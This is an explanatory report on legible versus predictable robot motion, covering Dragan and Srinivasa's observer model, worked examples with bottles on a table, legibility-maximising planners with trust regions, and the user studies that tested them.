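# Legible and predictable robot motion as signals of intent

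## What do legible and predictable mean, and why are they different?

Legibility and predictability are properties of a robot's movement. Researchers in human-robot interaction use them to describe how well an observer can make sense of what the robot does. An observer is a person or computer that watches an agent act and draws conclusions about its goal. The two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but they have had separate technical meanings in robotics since 2013, and a movement can have one property without the other.

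Suppose a robot hand reaches across a table for one of two bottles that stand ten centimetres apart. Anyone who knew which bottle it was reaching for would expect a straight reach. But the straight paths to the two bottles start from the same point, and halfway across the table they are only five centimetres apart, less than the width of the hand. For most of the reach, an observer who does not know the goal sees a movement that fits either bottle. If the hand instead swings wide to the right before closing on the right-hand bottle, the movement looks odd to someone who already knew the goal. But it lets the other observer tell early which bottle the robot is reaching for, because a reach for the left-hand bottle would not go so far to the right.

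*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion and formalized the distinction mathematically. The longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion "matches what an observer would expect, given the goal".

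In the first definition, the observer chooses among candidate goals, the goals that he or she considers possible (here, the two bottles). The observer sees a growing piece of the trajectory, the path of the movement through space and time from start to goal. The smaller the piece the observer needs to identify the goal, the more legible the motion. A lucky guess does not count because the observer has to be confident, and a movement that quickly convinces everyone of the wrong bottle is not legible either.

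The definition of predictability is easier to misread than that of legibility. It assumes that the observer already knows the robot's goal and, before the robot moves, expects it to get there in a particular way. The closer the actual trajectory is to the expected one, the more predictable it is. In ordinary usage, by contrast, a predictable robot is one whose next move a bystander can guess. Legibility and predictability both come in degrees, and both depend on the observer as well as the robot.

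Legibility and predictability involve inferences in opposite directions. Legibility concerns the inference from action to goal, such as working out which bottle a robot is reaching for from the way its hand moves. If you already know which bottle it is reaching for and are anticipating how the hand will move, you are inferring action from goal, which is the concern of predictability. Dragan and her colleagues took this distinction from developmental psychology, where Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, illustrate it with a friend in a kitchen. If you see her busy with a coffee machine and conclude that coffee will soon appear, you are inferring her goal from her actions. If she has told you that she is making coffee, you can infer from that goal that she will fetch water and heat it. People switch between the two inferences all the time. Someone who expects a friend to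 make instant coffee, but sees her hand move towards the tea bags, will infer that she is making tea and revise their expectations of what she will do next.

Dragan and Srinivasa explain the difference with handwriting, which is where the word "legible" comes from. People write carefully when someone else will read the text, but in a diary they fall back on habit and spend as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, so careful script would be less predictable even though it was more legible. The comparison leaves out timing, which matters for robots. A reader has the whole word on the page, but someone watching a robot's hand has to work out its intent before the motion is finished.

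### Why people expect efficient movement

Neither inference follows from what the observer sees or knows alone. Csibra and Gergely call both inverse problems, meaning that the available information allows too many solutions. A friend who wants coffee could start by planting a coffee bush, and the goal alone doesn't rule that out. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or play with it. People still settle such questions at a glance, so they must rely on some further assumption, much as vision relies on the assumption that light falls from above to judge whether a surface bulges or dips.

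The assumption that mattered most for robotics is the principle of rational action. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote paper for roboticists, Gergely explains that actions serve to bring about goals, and that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. An observer can use this principle to predict an action from a known goal, by working out the most efficient route to it, or to infer a goal from an observed action, by working out what the action would efficiently achieve.

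Even infants seem to reason this way. Gergely describes an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1995, in which twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the infants had grown used to this, the experimenters removed the obstacle and showed them two scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do. They looked significantly longer at the jump, which researchers in this field take as a sign of surprise, and the straight approach did not renew their interest. A control group first saw the same jump with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked equally long at both scenes, so the difference in the main experiment did not come from anything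 special about jumping. The infants in the main experiment seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest path once it was open.

Infants also infer goals and obstacles that they cannot see. Gergely reports that when one-year-olds are given an action and its goal, they infer a hidden obstacle that would make the action sensible. This complicates the case of the hand that swings wide, because an observer who knows the goal may conclude that something on the table is in the robot's way rather than that the robot is behaving strangely.

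The finding is useful to roboticists partly because circles on a screen have no faces, limbs or minds. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) calls the infants' system "non-mentalistic" because it relates an action to an end and to the constraints of the situation, without assuming that the agent has beliefs or desires. Csibra and Gergely list studies in which infants applied the principle to people, hands, puppets, geometric shapes and robots. They also discuss two rival accounts of how people find goals. In one, observers remember which effect usually followed a given action. In the other, they put themselves in the agent's place and ask what they would do. Memory doesn't help with a movement the observer has never seen, and putting oneself in the agent's place works badly when the agent has a different body. Robots often present both difficulties, so an account based on efficiency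 is more plausible here, even if people also use the other two with one another.

The principle has its own weakness, as Csibra and Gergely acknowledge, because an observer who knows too little about the agent's constraints will judge efficiency wrongly. Most people don't know which way a robot's elbow bends or which of its joints are slow, so a path that takes little motor effort may look inefficient to them. The evidence also comes from how long infants look at animated circles, which is an indirect measure of what infants expect and may not show how adults judge a mechanical arm. The principle gives a reasonable first guess at what an observer expects, but it can't establish what a particular person expects of a particular machine. Dragan and her colleagues later found that people differed over how the same robot ought to move.

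### What robotics had assumed

For most of its history, robot motion planning did not account for anyone watching the robot. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan uses the term "functional motion" for motion that starts in the right place, ends at the goal and hits nothing on the way. Finding such motion is called the piano mover's problem, and it is the only problem to solve for a robot alone in a factory cell. Many planners solve it by sampling arm positions at random until they can link some of them into a path to the goal. Such a planner may produce a different trajectory every time it runs, even when nothing around the robot has changed.

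Planners that minimise some cost, such as the length of the path, behave more regularly. If a bottle moves by a centimetre, the trajectory changes only a little. Dragan calls this consistent motion but distinguishes it from predictable motion, because the planner minimises whatever its programmers chose, which may have nothing to do with what an onlooker expects. A person might come to expect the motion after long experience with the robot, but nothing guarantees that it will match their expectations at first.

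Once robots began to share rooms with people, not being able to tell what a robot was doing became a practical problem. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) observe in *Expressing Thought* that a robot usually stands still while it computes a path, then suddenly moves. Even robotics researchers sometimes thought a robot was idle when it was computing, and its arms narrowly missed them when it moved.

The most common remedy was to make robots move as people expect. For example, in *Compact models of motor primitive variations for predictible reaching and obstacle avoidance*, Stulp, Oztop and colleagues (2009) recorded how humans reach for things, derived a set of standard reaches from the recordings, and had a humanoid robot reproduce them. The resulting motion was human-like and predictable, as intended. Several other groups went further and assumed that people will understand what a robot is doing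 if it moves as they expect. Dragan and Srinivasa find this assumption in papers from 2006, 2010 and 2012. In 2013, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch built it into their definition of legibility, which counted motion as legible only if it both expressed the robot's intention and matched people's expectations. Under that definition, legibility and predictability cannot conflict, because a wide swing that reveals the goal early but surprises people is not legible.

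Other planners tried to keep the robot where the person could see it. This can help the person understand the motion, but someone who sees a reach clearly may still be unable to tell what the robot is reaching for.

A different tradition comes from film animation. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a literature review, quotes a definition of robot animation as whatever enables a robot to express "identity, emotion and intention" when interacting with people. Disney animators had long taught that an action needs anticipation, a small preparatory movement that shows the audience what is coming, and follow-through, which brings the action to a believable end. John Lasseter of Pixar applied these rules to computer animation. A character about to snatch cheese from a mousetrap should look at it well before moving its paw, so that the audience sees the snatch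 as the character's own decision.

Takayama and her colleagues tested whether anticipatory movements help people tell what a robot is trying to do. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of a robot called the PR2 opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a visitor into a room or asking for help with plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought before it acted, for example by looking where it was about to turn or shifting slightly towards the object. In the others it made only the functional movements. The 273 participants saw clips that stopped before the task itself and wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do. The researchers then checked whether each answer contained a suitable verb, such as "open" or "enter" for the door.

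Takayama and colleagues found that forethought made no significant difference to how often people named the task, although it did influence how they perceived the robot. The keyword count is a coarse measure, and it recorded whether viewers got the task right, not how soon they could have done so. Still, the result suggests that a robot can look thoughtful without becoming easier to read. An animator's rule also gives a planner little guidance when the scene changes. "Anticipate" does not specify whether a hand should swing to the right, or how far, when the second bottle is ten centimetres away.

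### When the two coincide and when they part

The old assumption holds in many scenes, because predictable motion is also legible wherever only one candidate goal explains the movement. If there is a single bottle on a table, a straight reach is what anyone would expect from a hand going to pick it up, and the observer knows the goal almost at once because nothing else on the table would explain the movement. The same is true of two bottles at opposite ends of the table, because the first few centimetres of a straight reach rule one of them out.

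Two bottles side by side make an ambiguous scene, which in this report means one where the efficient movements to two or more candidate goals begin alike. Adding the second bottle does not make a straight reach less predictable, because someone who knows that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle still expects the same line. But the reach becomes much less legible, because an observer who does not know the goal cannot tell which bottle it is until close to the end. Predictability depends on how well the movement matches the one expected for a known goal, while legibility depends on how well it distinguishes that goal from the alternatives, so a nearby object can greatly reduce legibility without changing the robot's best path.

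Dragan traces the conflict to a difference between inferring an intention and conveying one. The observer sees one movement and compares the goals that might explain it, while the robot has one goal and compares the movements that might convey it. The most typical movement for a goal can be a poor signal because it may be nearly as typical of a neighbouring goal. A less typical movement is a better signal if it would be even stranger on the way to the other bottle. The wide swing to the right works because it is a detour on the way to the right-hand bottle but a much worse detour on the way to the left-hand one. Dragan and her colleagues turned this comparison into a model of the probability that an observer assigns to each goal.

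Predictable motion therefore fails as a signal in the scenes where a signal is most needed. When two people clear a table together, one sees the other reach for the empty water bottle and goes for the plate beside it without waiting for the bottle to be lifted. A robot's goal is obvious when only one object is left, but when several are close together, a partner who can't tell which one the robot is reaching for has to wait or risk a collision. He waits longest when the robot reaches in a straight line.

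Predictable motion is sometimes the better choice. If the person at the table has just asked for the right-hand bottle, they already know the robot's goal, so a wide swing takes extra time and may leave them wondering what the robot is avoiding. Dragan argues that a planner should choose between the two properties according to the situation, and that when the robot has to convey its goal, the planner must aim for legibility directly rather than rely on predictable motion to produce it.

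## How does an observer infer a goal from half a movement?

To plan for legibility, a robot must measure it, which requires estimating what an observer would believe at each moment of the movement. The robot therefore needs an observer model, which represents how a person watching infers the goal from what they see. Dragan and Srinivasa based theirs on the principle of rational action. If people expect efficient movement, they will take half a reach as evidence for goals it serves efficiently and against goals it serves badly. The model uses this idea to calculate a probability for each candidate goal at every point in the movement.

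### From cost to probability

The model starts with a cost function, C, which assigns lower numbers to more efficient trajectories. The simplest choice is path length. Dragan mostly uses half the integral of the squared speed, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed. People seem to reason about costs from an early age. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by age five, children explain what others do by assuming that those others plan for the best return.

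C represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's planner minimises. In principle, C covers everything the observer has expectations about, including the robot's elbow and gaze, whereas path length covers only the route of the hand.

An observer who was certain that the robot would take the cheapest path could make nothing of a reach that strayed from it by a millimetre, because such a reach would have zero probability whatever the goal. The model therefore allows costlier trajectories but makes them exponentially less likely:

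P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−C(trajectory))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(−C) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power −C. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.72, so five extra units make it about 150 times less likely.

Dragan derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose we know only the average cost an observer expects of the robot's movements. Many probability distributions have that average, and the principle selects the most spread-out one because it assumes nothing further. This gives exp(−λC), where C is a movement's cost and the constant λ sets how strict the observer is. An observer with a high λ expects movements close to the minimum cost and finds even a small detour surprising. Dragan absorbs λ into C, so multiplying the cost function by five describes a stricter observer. The derivation justifies the exponential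 as a default when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people's expectations really fall off at that rate.

### Weighing the goals against each other

Let S be the start of the movement and Q the point that the hand has reached. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the probability of a goal G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before the robot moved. Without other information, the model assigns every candidate goal the same prior, though the task or an earlier remark could favour one. P(S→Q | G) is the probability of seeing this piece of movement if the robot were heading for G. It is harder to calculate because the exponential rule applies to complete trajectories and the observer has seen only part of one.

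Dragan and Srinivasa consider every possible trajectory from S to G, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of the total begins with the observed piece. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the observed piece separates from its possible endings:

P(S→Q | G) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q)) × [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G] / [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G]

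A computer can calculate these sums exactly when the robot has few ways to move, but an arm with many joints requires too much computation. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sums with Laplace's method. High-cost paths contribute so little that most of each sum comes from the lowest-cost path and its close neighbours. Near the lowest-cost path, the cost rises roughly quadratically, so the sum is about exp(−C) for that path, multiplied by a factor that depends on how steeply the cost rises. If the cost function is quadratic, as the squared-speed cost is, this factor is constant and cancels when the observer compares goals. For other costs, including path length, leaving it out is a further simplification.

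With V_G(Q) as the lowest cost of reaching G from Q, the result is:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Dividing each goal's value by the total for all the candidates makes the probabilities add up to one.

The top line contains the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest cost of finishing it at G. The bottom line contains the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. The formula therefore compares this route to G with the best route. For every goal, it uses the lowest total cost still possible, because it assumes that the robot will finish as efficiently as it can from where it is now. Each goal loses probability according to how far this total exceeds the cost of the best route, so if the difference is large for G, G is probably not the goal.

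Without the denominator, the formula would favor the nearest object because the hand has less far to go to reach it. Dividing by it means the observer compares the route to each object with the most efficient route there from the hand's starting point.

If the observer applies one cost function to all the goals, C(S→Q) is the same for each of them and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The probabilities then depend on where the hand is now, not on how it got there. A hand that circled the table twice before arriving at Q would produce the same probabilities as one that went directly. A person who saw the circling might well doubt that the robot was reaching for any of the objects, but the formula cannot represent that doubt because it divides all the probability among the candidate goals.

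Researchers still use this model more than a decade later. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a planner whose path several observers can only partly see.

### Testing the idea on people

The formula is a form of inverse planning, which means working back from an action to the goal that would have made it a sensible choice. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern.

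In their first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right-hand corners, and a wall rising from the bottom edge stood in the circle's way. The wall was solid in some mazes and had a gap the circle could pass through in others. The researchers described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals, paused the animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was.

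The gap changed how people interpreted the same movement. When the wall was solid, a circle that went over the top could be heading for A or B, and people gave the two similar ratings. When there was a gap, a circle heading for B should have gone through it, so people who saw the circle go over the top rated B lower before it had passed the wall. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula would produce the same shift, because opening the gap lowers V_B(S), the cost of the best route to B, and so makes going over the top a wasteful way to reach B.

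Baker and his colleagues compared people's ratings with four models. Three were inverse planners. One assumed a single fixed goal, one let the goal change along the way, and one allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. The fourth model was a simple rule that used only the latest movement and picked the object it pointed towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the path up to its last pause and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw a circle make one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

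| Model | Judging the goal during the movement | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because all four models made similar predictions on most trials. They differed in mazes with a gap, once the circle had gone over the wall and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The simple rule then gave the two goals nearly equal probabilities. In the examples that Baker and colleagues describe, people still thought A almost twice as likely as B, so they were using the whole path.

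This is good evidence that people weigh efficiency when they infer goals, at least in a simple setting. The participants were few, all came from a pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and all knew from the start that the circle had a goal. The researchers also assumed that people expected the circle to keep its path short, which they acknowledge needs its own test. Movement on a grid seen from above is also much easier to judge than the movement of a jointed arm.

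The results also show a weakness in the legibility model, which assumes one fixed goal and so most closely resembles the model that performed worst in the table. That may do little harm in a single reach of a few seconds, which is too short for the robot to change goals. The third experiment's findings are more worrying for a robot that swings wide. The further the circle strayed from the direct route, and the more often it passed through the same spot, the more strongly people concluded that it meant to visit that spot. People who repeatedly saw a robot's hand swing out to the right might likewise conclude that it had a goal there.

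### Scoring a whole movement

Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability score follows from the first step of the model:

Predictability = exp(−C(trajectory))

The most efficient trajectory to the goal gets the highest score. A longer reach scores lower even if it is perfectly straight, so the score is useful only for comparing trajectories with the same start and goal.

The legibility score uses the probability of the true goal at every moment. With Q(t) as the position of the hand at time t and T as the duration of the movement, it is:

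Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | S→Q(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is an average over time in which f(t) sets how much each moment counts. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) requires only that the weighting emphasise early cues. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, which falls steadily to zero at the end, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the same weighting with path length as the cost. With this weighting, the first half of the movement accounts for three quarters of the total. A perfect score of 1 would require the observer to be certain from the first instant, which is impossible if two goals start out equally likely.

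An average avoids having to decide how confident an observer must be to count as knowing the goal. But it measures earliness as a fraction of the movement. If the cost function is path length and the robot follows the same path at half the speed, the score stays the same even though the person waits twice as long.

Predictability and legibility scores can rank the same two movements in opposite orders. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated both scores for two reaches by HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. The more direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while the one that curved outwards scored 0.42 and 0.67.

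### Two bottles, worked through

The example of the two bottles on the table shows where such differences come from. The hand starts at (0, 0), and the bottles stand half a metre in front of it and ten centimetres apart, at (1, 10) and (−1, 10), where one unit is five centimetres. The robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle, but the observer initially thinks both bottles are equally likely to be the goal. The cost of a path is five times its length.

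Suppose first that the hand goes straight to the right-hand bottle. A fifth of the way along, it is at (0.2, 2). Compared with the shortest path to each bottle, a route through this point is no longer for the right-hand bottle and only 0.05 units longer for the left-hand one. Multiplying that extra length by five gives 0.25, and exp(−0.25) is 0.78. The right-hand bottle's probability is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.78), or 0.56, which is little better than chance.

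Now suppose the hand moves diagonally to (2, 2) and then straight to the right-hand bottle. This path is 10.89 units long, 8% longer than the direct path of 10.05. At (2, 2), the wasted cost is 4.2 if the right-hand bottle is the goal and 6.6 if the left-hand one is. The difference of 2.4 makes the right-hand bottle about 11 times as likely as the left-hand one, with a probability of 0.92.

Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a trajectory can become more legible either by fitting the true goal better or by fitting the other goals worse. The detour fits both bottles worse than the straight reach did, so it is more legible only because its fit to the left-hand bottle worsens more.

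If the hand moves at constant speed, the legibility score rises from 0.65 for the straight path to 0.85 for the detour, but predictability falls sharply. The detour is only four centimetres longer, but its cost is 4.2 higher, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about 67 times less likely than the straight path (exp(−4.2) ≈ 1/67).

Both results depend on how strict the observer is, because a stricter observer is more surprised by a detour and learns more from it. If the cost were the path length alone, without the multiplier of five, the detour would be only 2.3 times less likely than the straight path, and the right-hand bottle's probability at (2, 2) would be only 0.62.

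### Adding a third object

Suppose there is also a cup at (3, 10), ten centimetres to the right of the right-hand bottle, and the observer initially considers all three objects equally likely to be the goal. The robot's goal is still the right-hand bottle, and it makes the same detour. The table shows what the observer would infer when the hand is at (2, 2).

| Possible goal | Best route from the start | Best route through (2, 2) | Wasted cost | Probability without the cup | Probability with the cup |
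|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand bottle | 10.05 | 11.37 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Right-hand bottle | 10.05 | 10.89 | 4.2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Cup | 10.44 | 10.89 | 2.3 | – | 0.87 |

The observer is now fairly confident of the wrong object, the cup. The cup and the right-hand bottle are the same distance from (2, 2), so a rule that picks the nearer object could not separate them. The cup is seven times as likely as the bottle because it was further from the start. Even a direct trip to the cup would be longer, so going through (2, 2) would waste less movement.

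The straight reach does better here. At (0.2, 2) it gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.39, and over the whole movement it scores 0.49 for legibility, against 0.27 for the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same pattern with three goals arranged in a row. The most legible trajectory to the middle goal was also the most predictable, because swinging to either side would suggest one of its neighbours.

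Adding the cup reversed the ranking without changing either movement, so a trajectory is legible only relative to the goals the observer has in mind. If the person at the table hasn't noticed the cup, or knows that the robot never handles cups, the probability of 0.92 still applies.

Prior beliefs also matter. Suppose there is no cup, but the person has just asked for the left-hand bottle and so thinks it four times as likely as the other. The detour would then raise the right-hand bottle's probability to only 0.74 at (2, 2). On the straight path, that probability would be 0.24 at (0.2, 2), so the person would still expect the robot to bring the left-hand bottle.

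*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies legible motion to robots that share hallways with people. In its model, the observer's inference depends only on the set of candidate intents and the cost of the movement. The robot cannot derive either from its own trajectory, so its designers have to supply both, as assumptions about the person watching.

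## How does a robot plan a legible movement, and how much exaggeration is too much?

The legibility score only ranks movements, so a planner also needs a way to generate them. It can't score every possible path, because a hand can cross even an empty table in infinitely many ways. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a method that starts with one trajectory and improves it in small steps.

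### Improving a path step by step

The planner stores the trajectory as a list of waypoints, the robot's positions at successive moments. It starts with the most efficient trajectory, which is also the most predictable. For the two bottles, that is the straight reach.

For every waypoint, the planner then works out which small shift would raise the legibility score fastest. Mathematicians call this set of directions the gradient. With the observer model described above, it takes this form:

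push at time t ∝ f(t) × P(true goal) × [sum over all goals G of P(G) × (slope of V_G − slope of V_true)]

The probabilities are the observer's beliefs when the hand is at that waypoint. V_G is the lowest cost of finishing at G, V_true is the same for the true goal, and each slope points in the direction in which cost rises fastest. As Dragan explains in her thesis, the push moves each waypoint to where the true goal has a lower cost to reach and the other goals have a higher one. Each rival goal is weighted by its probability, so the one that the observer is most likely to mistake for the true goal affects the push most.

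With only two candidate goals, the size of the push depends on the true goal's probability multiplied by the other's. This product is 0.25 when the observer considers both goals equally likely, 0.07 when the true goal's probability is 0.92, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The push is therefore small where the goal is already clear. The weighting f(t) increases the push on early waypoints.

If each waypoint moved independently, the path would soon become jagged. The planner prevents this by smoothing the pushes before it applies them:

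new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient

The constant η keeps the steps small, because the gradient is accurate only near the current path. The matrix M⁻¹ smooths each step. Dragan and Srinivasa derive it from the squared-speed cost, so that pushing one waypoint also moves its neighbours, by amounts that shrink evenly towards the ends of the path. The start and the goal stay fixed. The planner then calculates the gradient for the new path and repeats the process. Some of their illustrations use tiny steps and up to 100,000 repetitions, but Dragan notes that a few repetitions are enough with larger steps.

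For the two bottles, this procedure makes the path bulge to the right. Disney's animators taught exaggeration as a principle, but nobody programmed it into the planner. It follows from the score alone, so the planner can also compute which way to exaggerate for a new arrangement of objects.

### What changes the shape of the path

A legible path has to depart further from the predictable one when the goals are closer together or the reach is shorter. On a short reach, the robot could switch to the other bottle with little extra movement, so the observer can't rule that bottle out as easily. The table shows the size of both effects in the earlier example, giving the probability that the right-hand bottle is the goal under the same cost function.

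| Scene | Straight reach, a fifth of the way along | Detour, at its widest point |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles 10 cm apart, 50 cm away | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Bottles 5 cm apart, 50 cm away | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Bottles 5 cm apart, 25 cm away, with the detour also at half size | 0.53 | 0.77 |

When the bottles are five centimetres apart but still half a metre away, the hand would have to swing about 22 centimetres to the right, instead of ten, to bring the probability back to 0.92. In the half-size scene, it would have to swing about 11 centimetres over a reach of 25 centimetres.

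The time weighting determines where along the path the exaggeration comes. If early moments count for much more than later ones, the hand swings out soon after it starts and spends the rest of the movement returning to an ordinary approach. Dragan notes that in the extreme case the whole signal comes at the beginning. A weighting that falls off more slowly puts the widest part of the swing later.

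When a goal lies between two others, the planner has no direction in which to exaggerate. In the example with three goals in a row, the gradient pushes the path right, away from the left neighbour, and equally far left, away from the right neighbour. The pushes cancel, so the straight path to the middle object is also the most legible. Dragan concludes that legible planning has little advantage over predictable planning as scenes become more complex. However, a robot can calculate in advance how legible its movement to each object could be, and use this to decide which to handle first. If it takes one of the outer objects first, the middle one has only one neighbour left, and the planner can exaggerate the movement towards it.

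In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues replayed movements of a physical Baxter robot's arm towards one of many targets in front of it. A summary from Rutgers University reports that people could tell the target more easily when the hand pointed at it and moved towards it in a straight line. The straight line fits what the model implies for crowded scenes, but a planner that scores only the hand's position would not account for where the hand points.

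People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, and the cost function should reflect that. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost that balances smooth movement against distance from obstacles, taken from an existing motion planner called CHOMP. In their example, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than the predictable path did, because that route separated the two goals. The cost represents what the observer expects, not the danger of a collision, so a robot needs separate protection against collisions. Dragan's thesis adds this by having the planner reduce an obstacle penalty while it raises legibility.

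The procedure can also stop at a path that is more legible than similar paths but not the most legible overall. If the first trajectory passes to the left of an obstacle, small improvements may never move it to the right, even if a path there is much more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa show that different starting trajectories can lead to different final ones. They add that the score may have several peaks even with no obstacles and the simple squared-speed cost, so starting from the most predictable path doesn't guarantee the most legible result. A planner can reduce the risk by starting from several different paths and keeping the best result, but that multiplies the computation.

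### Why the score alone goes too far

With two goals, the procedure never reaches a best path, because swinging the hand further to the right always raises the score.

This follows from the squared-speed cost. At any given moment, the lowest cost of finishing at a bottle is proportional to the square of the hand's distance from it. Suppose the bottles stand at −1 and 1, and the hand is a distance x to the right of the line midway between them. The squared distance to the left-hand bottle exceeds the squared distance to the right-hand one by (x + 1)² − (x − 1)², which is 4x. This difference grows without limit as the hand moves to the right, and each further step of equal width multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand bottle by the same factor.

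Suppose two bottles start out equally likely to be the goal, and each five-centimetre shift of the hand triples the odds in favour of the right-hand one. Its probability rises to 0.75 after five centimetres, 0.90 after ten and 0.96 after fifteen. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an unrestricted planner would eventually move the hand metres out of its way to reach a nearby bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the legibility gradient always points from the wrong goal towards the right one and vanishes only at infinity, where the motion is also infinitely inefficient.

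The score does not penalize a path that takes the hand far out of its way, because the observer model compares only the two bottles. A person who sees such a path may think that the robot is broken or has another goal altogether, which Dragan calls the "something else" hypothesis. An observer who takes this hypothesis seriously is no longer comparing the bottles in the way the score assumes.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to limit how unexpected the trajectory may become:

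maximise Legibility(trajectory), subject to C(trajectory) ≤ β

They call the set of trajectories within this limit a trust region because they think the observer model can be trusted there. In the example with the two bottles, a trajectory's cost equals its length in centimetres. The straight reach is 50.2 cm long and the detour is 54.5 cm, so a β of 52 would rule out the detour. It would still let the hand swing about 6.5 cm to the right, at which point the right-hand bottle has a probability of 0.83.

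The planner increases the legibility score as before until the cost reaches β. After that, it removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still change shape, for instance by swinging earlier, as long as its total cost does not rise. At this cost limit, the method amounts to maximising legibility minus a penalty for cost.

Dragan acknowledges that the trust region only approximates what she wanted. A fuller model would include "something else" as a candidate and calculate its probability during the movement. That model would still need tuning, because someone would have to set the probability that the observer gives to "something else" before the movement starts. The trust region keeps the planner away from the paths where the observer model is most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't change the model itself.

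### Testing the limit on people

If the reasoning behind the trust region is right, people should find movements easier to read as β increases up to a point, and harder to read beyond it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this prediction with seven versions of a movement in which a dot on a screen headed for one of two goals. One version was the predictable path, labelled β = 0 for convenience. The others were the best paths the planner found with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

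They recruited 320 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check, they had 297 responses. Each participant watched only one version of the video, which lasted 28 seconds, long enough that differences in reaction time would matter little. Participants stopped the video as soon as they felt confident of the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

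The size of the trust region had a clear effect on people's scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001). Differences between the seven versions accounted for about a fifth of the variation (η² = .2). All five versions with a β of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable path, and the average was highest at 40. This is good evidence that the planner can make a simple movement easier to read and that a very tight limit loses much of the benefit.

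The predicted decline did not appear. Average scores stopped rising after β = 40 but did not fall significantly, and the version with β = 320 still did significantly better than the one with β = 10. Dragan and Srinivasa could rule out a fall of 2.81 points or more between β = 40 and β = 320, though only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

Individual scores showed that people who saw the widest swings tended to answer either very early or at the very end. Those who answered early had stopped the video before the strangest part of the movement, so their scores don't measure how it would have affected them. Those who waited until the end could see the dot arrive. The measure was therefore poor at detecting confusion in the middle of the movement.

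A follow-up study addressed this gap. Its 90 participants watched exactly half of the movement, in the version with β = 0, 40 or 320. They then named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers combined confidence with accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted against a version.

Confidence differed between the three versions (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = 0.03) and was highest at β = 40. For the most important comparison, between β = 40 and β = 320, Dragan and Srinivasa report t(57) = 2.43 and p = 0.45. These figures are inconsistent, because a t of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about 0.02, or just under 0.05 after the usual correction for comparing three groups. The printed value is probably a typo for 0.045, but it appears in the conference paper, the journal article and the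 thesis. Whichever value is right, the evidence that confidence fell is modest.

The answers about "neither goal" give much stronger evidence. People who saw the version with β = 320 believed significantly more often that the dot was going somewhere else (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001). This result supports the explanation for the trust region more directly than the confidence ratings do, because it shows that people considered a possibility the observer model leaves out.

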